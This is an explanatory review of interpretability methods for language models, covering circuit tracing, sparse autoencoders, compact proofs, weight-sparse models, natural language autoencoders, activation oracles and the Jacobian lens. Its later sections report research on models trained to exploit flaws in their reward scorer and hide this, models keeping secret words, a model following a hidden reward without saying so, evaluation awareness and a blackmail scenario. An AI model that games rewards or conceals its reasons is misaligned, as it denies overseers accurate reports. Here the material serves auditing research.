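| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
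| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Depending on the output weights, neurons A and B can compute XOR (A − 2B), OR (A − B) or AND (B alone). A researcher who had only descriptions of the neurons could not tell which of the three functions the network computes. The weights are easy to look up for two neurons, but in a large model thousands of neurons feed into each result, and attention heads, which the neuron studies do not try to label, determine which earlier tokens contribute.

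In networks trained on modular addition and on reorderings, researchers also described single neurons correctly without fully explaining the computation. Readable neurons would make such computations easier to investigate in large models, because researchers could start from the network's own parts. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata also considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

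## How much of a large model current explanations cover

Cammarata estimates that a person can name the main function of 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B. Coverage can also mean the share of a model's performance that remains when an explanation replaces the network, or the share of its behaviours that researchers can explain from input to output.

These figures can differ greatly. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons, and researchers have correctly labelled 900 of them. Each task depends on 20 neurons scattered at random, and the model can still do the task if one of them is missing. The researchers then build a replacement model from only the labelled neurons.

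| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Neurons with a correct label | 90% |
| Tasks the replacement can still do | 39% |
| Tasks for which every neuron has a label | 12% |

The chance that all 20 of a task's neurons have labels is about 0.9^20, or 12%. Another 27% of tasks have just one unlabeled neuron, so the replacement can do them even though nobody can fully explain how the original does. If each task depended on 100 neurons, fewer than one task in 10,000 would have a label for every neuron, and even those labels would not fully explain how the original does the task.

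### Circuit tracing, step by step

Anthropic designed circuit tracing to explain how a model gets from an input to a single answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Circuit Tracing*, using an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the feed-forward stages will add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing a layer's activations. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's feed-forward stage and every later one. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and its reconstruction error is 21.7%.

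A replacement model uses these features in place of all the feed-forward stages and keeps the original attention heads. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The team excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, which kept easy tokens from inflating the result.

The replacement gives a different answer from the original model half the time, so it can't explain every answer. The researchers therefore adapt it to each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token attends to the others) at their values from the original run. The adapted replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence for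 the explanation, because the error terms guarantee the match.

Researchers next draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow between nodes is the activation of its source multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can see how much of that input came from error terms. No arrows lead into an error term, so the graph doesn't show what produced it.

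Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning program typically removes about 90% of the nodes, while the amount of behaviour explained falls by only 20%. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand under labels such as "Texas".

Finally, researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons, which makes it less likely that the circuit is an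 artifact of the transcoder.

Researchers can calculate two further measures of coverage from the graphs. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms. The replacement score counts only influence that researchers can follow from the prompt to the output without meeting an error term. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate from step to step. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, researchers can follow 64% of the influence back through two steps and 41% through four.

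### How Haiku plans a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Because the model writes one token at a time, the researchers expected it to start the second line without a planned rhyme and choose one only when it reached the end. Features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would then have combined at the last word to favour "rabbit".

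The researchers traced the graph back to the line break instead. Features for rhyming with "it" were active on that word, at the end of the first line. These fed into features at the line break for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then fed into features that were active just before the last word and raised the probability of "rabbit".

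To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line-break token.

The plan also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku used a transition that suited "habit" and wrote the rest of the line differently, so that it ended naturally with "habit".

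The team then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, Haiku normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This last test shows that the features can control how a line ends, but not that Haiku normally uses them to rhyme, since "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". The suppression experiments are better evidence of planning because they removed a plan that Haiku had formed by itself. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may not have learned features for some of the words.

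The explanation of the couplet is also incomplete, because the graph takes attention patterns as given. It shows that information travels from the line break to the end of the second line, but not what makes the attention heads attend to the line break.

### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they warn that even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate depends on their judgment and choice of prompts, so it doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of Haiku's behaviour.

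Attention causes some of the clearest failures. In one prompt, "Aunt Sally" appears early and the word "Aunt" appears again later. Haiku then predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the step in which an attention head attends to a token that followed "Aunt" before. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that a feature had marked B as the correct answer, but not how Haiku determined that 1945 was right.

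Error terms can hide a computation completely. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, but the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. This gap is particularly worrying because attackers often use unusual text to get around a model's safety training.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something has suppressed a feature. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know why these features were inactive, but has to guess which of the millions of inactive features to examine.

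The transcoder can also divide a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. This makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts.

The interventions are a fairly loose test. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the most effect. When they made the same change in the adapted replacement and in the original model, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical). The differences grew over the following layers, so the graphs are less reliable for long chains of computation. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety.

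### Newer graphs

Researchers have since worked on several of these problems. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a method from July 2025 that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs. ADAG automates the grouping and labelling, which could save a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, not counting the experiments to check it.

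*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its attention heads attend to fewer tokens. To account for 90% of the influence behind an arrow in the model's graph, researchers needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in the ordinary GPT-2. For a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", they needed five heads instead of more than forty. However, the original model may work differently, so a graph of the retrained model may not explain it.

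Better transcoders have brought smaller gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests letting a transcoder use more features in some layers than in others. With the same total of 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008. Another design had the worst reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score, because it used 452 features per token. A longer explanation can therefore score higher without being more accurate.

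An explanation can also score highly and still get the model's steps wrong. Suppose a model computes B from A, and then C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can have one feature for A that writes directly to both of the later layers. This gives the right outputs and uses fewer active features, which the transcoder's training rewards. But the graph no longer shows that C depends on B, so someone relying on it would wrongly predict that changing B would not affect C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a small network with a known circuit.

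These newer results concern the size of the graphs and the share of influence that features carry. They don't update the estimate that a person learned something useful for one prompt in four.

### Why 97.5% of the loss can be a poor result

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. To measure how much performance an explanation keeps, papers on sparse autoencoders often report the "loss recovered":

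loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Researchers measure the "loss with reconstruction" after replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version of them, and the "loss with zeros" after replacing the activations with zeros.

In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, inserting an autoencoder into GPT-2 XL raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06. This corresponds to a typical drop of about 16% in the probability of the correct token. With zeros, the loss was above 10, so the loss recovered was about 97.5%. But a model that guessed evenly among all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The high percentage mostly shows that the autoencoder is much better than destroying the model. Replacing the loss with zeros by a lower figure in the formula gives a very different impression of the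 same autoencoder:

| Loss used for comparison | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 91.5% |
| 3.5 | 71.0% |

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* recommends asking instead how much compute it would take to train a new model to the same loss. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.2. An autoencoder that raises the loss by 0.2 then makes the model only as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute, and a rise of 0.4 corresponds to a hundredth. This measure accounts for the fact that small improvements take much more compute as models get better.

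The best result Bushnaq knew of was for an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million features. Inserting it into GPT-4 raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with only 10% as much compute, a figure that *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports. Bushnaq guessed that for most autoencoders the equivalent was 1% to 10% of the compute, or worse. These figures are for a single layer, and tracing a circuit requires replacing several, which may raise the loss further.

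One person who replied to Bushnaq pointed out that equivalent compute depends on a curve for converting loss into compute, and that the right curve is hard to find. The same reply noted that an autoencoder may be useful even if it scores badly. A good score also doesn't prove understanding, because using a model's own neurons as the explanation reproduces the model perfectly even if nobody knows what any of them do. And a score of 10% of the compute doesn't mean that the features capture 10% of the mechanisms, because common words are easy to predict.

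### Proofs that measure understanding

A compact proof uses an interpretation to guarantee a network's accuracy. Jason Gross, lead author of the 2024 paper that introduced the method, explains it in a podcast interview, *40* (Filan, 2025).

Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Running it on half of the inputs proves that it is at least 50% accurate, if it gets them all right. With this method, the guaranteed accuracy grows only in proportion to the computation. An interpretation is valuable if it leads to a higher guarantee for the same computation. A shorter proof indicates that the interpretation compresses the network more, and a guarantee closer to the true accuracy indicates that it is more faithful.

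Gross's team tested this on a transformer that receives a list of numbers and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no feed-forward stage. Running it on every list of four numbers takes about a minute, but this soon becomes impossible for longer lists. If each number has 64 possible values, there are about 17 million lists of four numbers and more than 10^36 lists of twenty.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The researcher can group the lists by their largest number, next-largest number and last number, which determines the head's query. For lists with a largest number of 50 and a next-largest of 40, the proof only has to show that the smaller numbers can't outweigh the 50, even in the worst combination. If it succeeds, the model's answer is proven correct for every list in the group. There are at most 64³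 groups, or about 260,000, however long the lists are. Grouping by only two of these numbers would give at most 4,096 groups and a shorter proof, but each group would include worse combinations, so the guarantee would probably be weaker.

Wu and colleagues used the same approach to compare the rival accounts of networks that combine reorderings. It works on these small networks, but Gross is not yet trying to prove anything about models the size of GPT-4. Noise is a major obstacle to such proofs. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant parts of a network each add or subtract 0.01 at random. They mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around 1. A proof has to rule out the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 100, and a margin that is safe in practice may be far smaller than 100.

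Researchers can try to train the model to remove this noise, and Gross advises projects that are trying to do so. The noise is harder to remove when it comes from circuits that are important for other inputs. Gross has not found a seemingly fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, but that is weak evidence that such proofs will become practical.

The method may be useful sooner for judging interpretations written by AI systems. Only the time it takes to check a proof counts, so an AI system could search for one for as long as necessary. People could then judge the result by the proof's length and guarantee, without trusting the system's account of the network.

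### Models trained to be readable

Researchers can train a new model that is easier to explain, instead of explaining an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the share they removed. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

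The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. When they removed a circuit and left everything else, performance on its task fell sharply.

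One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The team could draw the whole circuit, which has nine connections. In the first feed-forward stage, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. The team has therefore explained the task almost completely, but much of what these components do is still unexplained.

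Another circuit helped the team correctly predict a mistake the model would make. To decide whether a list of items is inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for one that isn't nested. When the team tested longer lists, the complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

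Sparse models take far more compute to train than ordinary models, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. With a fixed number of weights, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 review. By comparison, GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights.

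A small circuit may also misrepresent the sparse model it came from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated part of the work and again found that sparse models tended to have smaller circuits. But the search could also find a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 parts.

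In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences with two names. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. The full model was also 81% accurate when both people had the same gender, but many of the circuits did the task differently from the full model and got nearly all of those sentences wrong.

These results are evidence against the search program, not against training with sparse weights. The researcher also set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The researcher thinks that using averages might have produced larger but more faithful circuits. This criticism applies less to the bracket-counting explanation, because it correctly predicted a mistake by the complete model.

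To explain ordinary models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each stage. They train the sparse model to work even when a run switches from one model to the other partway through. Their results are preliminary, and a sparse model that translates well could still use a different algorithm from the ordinary model. Ordinary models' failures on long nested lists suggest that some findings from sparse models carry over, but ordinary models might fail for another reason. To find out, researchers would have to look for the averaging step inside an ordinary model and change it.

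## Whether plain-language readings of activations can be trusted

Most of the methods discussed so far require a person to work out what a neuron or feature means. Other methods convert activations directly into words, often by training a language model to describe them. This saves a lot of work, but a language model's description will sound plausible whether or not it matches anything the network computed.

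### Explain, simulate, score

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published an automatic way to describe neurons and test the descriptions, which they applied to GPT-2. It had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages with the neuron's activation listed beside each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a passage.
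3. A program compared the predictions with the real activations. The score was based on their correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if the description is no help.

Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to baseball, when it really responds to sport in general.

| Word | Real activation | Prediction from "baseball" |
|---|---|---|
| pitcher | 9 | 10 |
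| umpire | 8 | 10 |
| bat | 7 | 10 |
| cricket | 6 | 0 |
| rain | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.77 for all five words and 0.98 without "cricket". A wrong description can therefore get an almost perfect score if the test passages leave out the cases that would expose it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found this problem in 2021. The apparent meaning of the BERT neuron mentioned earlier changed from one collection of texts to another, and so did the apparent meanings of directions that combine many neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each collection covering only a small fraction of possible English sentences. A neuron that responds to something complicated can therefore look simple in every collection. The researchers recommended testing descriptions on several collections.

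### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

A neuron's description summarises its behaviour over many texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted a description of everything a model represents at one token. Their method uses two further copies of the model. The first, called the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original list of numbers and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of

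‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the sum of the squared errors. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, writing several descriptions of the same activation and getting a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The finished systems for three Claude models accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so between a fifth and two fifths of it never made it into the text.

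This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The team prevented this by first training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The descriptions therefore began as one model's guesses about another, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. To check whether the finished descriptions contained a hidden code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

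The descriptions still contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The team could only check claims about the input text. They point out that it is natural to be similarly doubtful of claims about the model's thoughts, which nobody can look up.

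Training doesn't remove such errors, partly because even the wrong chronicle's name indicates that the topic is Korean history, which helps the reconstructor produce an activation closer to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue on these grounds that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is accurate.

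In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that Anthropic released for describing the activations of open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Even so, a separate model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two look somewhat like the real name, but anyone who took them literally would be misled.

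The percentages of unsupported claims may overstate the errors, because a correct report of an unspoken thought would also lack support in the source text. But invented names are plainly errors. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in their Claude systems stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved.

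The objective can also fail to reward a true description. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the description correctly states that it is horizontal. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is 2. Without the description, the average error of that guess is also 2, because the error is 2 when the activation points up or down. The description rules out half of the possibilities but doesn't reduce the average error. Lek and colleagues therefore trained a version that rewards text for narrowing down the range of possible activations. This version kept most of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims.

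Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used another model to reward claims it could verify from the text and penalise claims it could show to be false. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. But when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Even when limited to the last 50 rounds, the method rewards only accuracy about the text, so it may not make claims about the reasoning of the model being interpreted more reliable.

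### Asking an activation questions

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model thinks the user is a woman. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by giving a copy of the model further training on about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about the instructions a chatbot had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the activation. To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own residual stream h at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length as h:

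new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

One test of oracles used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the prompts. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the models' internals.

Oracles also produce made-up answers, and the question gives them material for these. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle they had trained about a model's response to a request to bypass electronic locks. Its answer was a confident but irrelevant account of how users choose memorable brand names. Simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. The team gives more weight to a verbalizer's unprompted statement that the user seems to be Russian than to an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

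*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that some oracles answer "no" to almost everything. On one test for flattery, an oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" still separated cases with flattery from cases without it fairly well (an AUROC of 0.83), so they carried information that its answers did not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with another bias, a preference for whichever option comes last. To offset it, the researchers asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", asked again with the options reversed, and averaged the results.

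Repeating a question also helps. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues got the right word from 46.6% of single answers. When they kept only the cases where at least eight out of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained. Checking for agreement filters out random guesses but not a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens involves no second language model that could make things up. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the small effect that a change in the residual stream at a middle layer has on the stream at the final layer, for the same token and later ones. A table called a Jacobian lists these effects for every pair of numbers in the two streams. The researchers average the tables over a thousand prompts to get one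 table, J, for each layer. They then read an activation h as

word scores = W × normalise(J × h)

where W is the model's own unembedding. The result is a ranking of the vocabulary by how strongly such an activation tends, across many contexts, to make the model produce each word, now or later.

The lens averages an activation's effect over many contexts, so it shows a general tendency rather than how the model uses the activation in one sentence. If an activation raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one context, 1 in another and 2 in a third, its average effect is 2. But if it raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the average is zero, and the lens would miss the effect even though it occurs in every context.

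Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the reading at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team measured how much of the activation lay along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

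The "spider" direction might have partly encoded "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

Combinations of up to 25 of the lens's word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but this small share has a large effect on the answers. The team built directions for the middle steps without using the lens, then split each into the part the lens can express and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest, which carried most of the variance, did so in 28% of cases. That fell to 6% when the team stopped the swap from altering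 the first part later in the computation. So the part the lens can express is important for this kind of question, but most of what the model represents does not appear in the lens's readings.

The original lens gives mostly meaningless words in the first third of a model's layers, and it can name only concepts that fit in a single token. The R-lens, which *U-Space* (2026) credits to Blank and colleagues, uses a different rule to trace effects back through the network, with the aim of improving readings at early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some token positions contribute very noisy effects that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each and combines the tables, largely discarding the clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words, which can make readings look more sensible without making them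 more accurate. The better evidence for the new lens is that it more reliably found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning in their tests.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens mathematically as a straight-line approximation to the rest of the network, and use the analysis to improve its readings. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends readings from single words to phrases. One useful safeguard in that paper is to keep the list of candidate phrases fixed, swap in a different activation and see whether the ranking changes.

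### Could the prompt alone explain the reading?

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a verbalizer could infer roughly what the text was and then describe a model's likely reasoning about it. The description might be correct, but a person could have guessed all of it by reading the prompt.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two forerunners of today's verbalizers on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method got 64% right on average, but the same model also got 64% when it received only the text. These questions therefore could not show whether the method had read anything beyond the prompt.

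The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people and applied the method to its activations. In one version, people's names fitted their details, so a name could suggest a nationality. In another, the researchers shuffled the details, and in a third they made up both the names and the details.

| Biographies the model had learned | Country correct, from activations | Country correct, from text only |
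|---|---|---|
| Details fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Details shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% |

The method did well only where a stereotype would have been enough to guess the answer. The researchers also tried the reverse, pairing a verbalizer that had learned about the made-up people with a model that had not. The verbalizer still named the right favourite food 45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck explains some of the correct ones, but most of them probably came from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

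The later oracles did better on this point, recovering some secret words that were not in the prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) did something similar by subtracting the original model's activations from those of each secret-keeping model. Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of these models.

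The evidence for natural language autoencoders is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests. Bazzani and Mossing chose harder questions, such as what an essay writer's native language is. Qwen3-8B answered these better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, so the descriptions revealed information that was in its activations but missing from its direct answers. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen did with either, so a stronger model could find this information without the descriptions.

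One of the original paper's most impressive results has a related weakness. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents using an autoencoder found the underlying cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the modified model, so it had already been trained on the documents that described the flaws. The information it gave may therefore have come from its own weights rather than from the activation, which may not matter to an auditor but does matter to someone who wants to know what the model was computing at that token.

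The Jacobian lens cannot bring in outside knowledge in this way, but its readings can still be uninformative. Anyone could guess from the prompt that the model had to think of a spider, though the swap makes the reading more informative than that guess.

### Does a change to the activation change both the reading and the behaviour?

Activation patching can test a reading the same way it tests a circuit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to finish the couplet about the carrot, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to the model's own made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. Substituting the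 whole activation reconstructed from the edited description had no effect.

An edit that mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. When the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations and added the resulting difference to those activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The behaviour is fragile, though, and the team could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

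The team also tested the link in the other direction, checking whether changing the activations changed the descriptions. Steering Opus 4.6 towards the belief that it was in a test made its descriptions mention tests more often, and steering it away made them mention tests less often. Still, the descriptions are a poor measure of how strongly the model holds this belief. In one blackmail scenario, the belief appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own written reasoning, partly because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

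Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles by comparing models before and after training on risky financial advice. They gave the oracle the difference between the two models' activations on the same harmless prompt, and it identified the subject of the training, which it could not have inferred from the prompt.

The Jacobian lens has been tested the most thoroughly in this way, and the tests also show where a correct reading can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and used the lens's directions to replace "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings for both tasks, but only the first depended on it, so a word in the readings may play no part in the task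 at hand. A missing word also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When the model had to break lines at a consistent width, no numbers appeared in the readings, although it must have been keeping track of the length.

### Does the reading predict new cases?

A reading is most useful when it helps someone predict something they have not yet seen. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of the model's activations showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before any obvious clue appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and found such examples when they searched the training data.

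Gurnee and colleagues tested predictions more systematically. If "France" in the lens is the model's general representation of the country, swapping it for "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent together. The model gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst, so the lens's direction for a word is a better guide to the model's concept in some subjects than in others.

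These predictions involved changing the activation or searching the training data. Tools that only read activations did badly in a broader test, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary use and looked for prompt changes that would stop it. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

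Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such a change would affect the behaviour. It could read the conversation, and in some runs could also consult an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them. The tools supplied useful facts in some cases but misled the predictor in others. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

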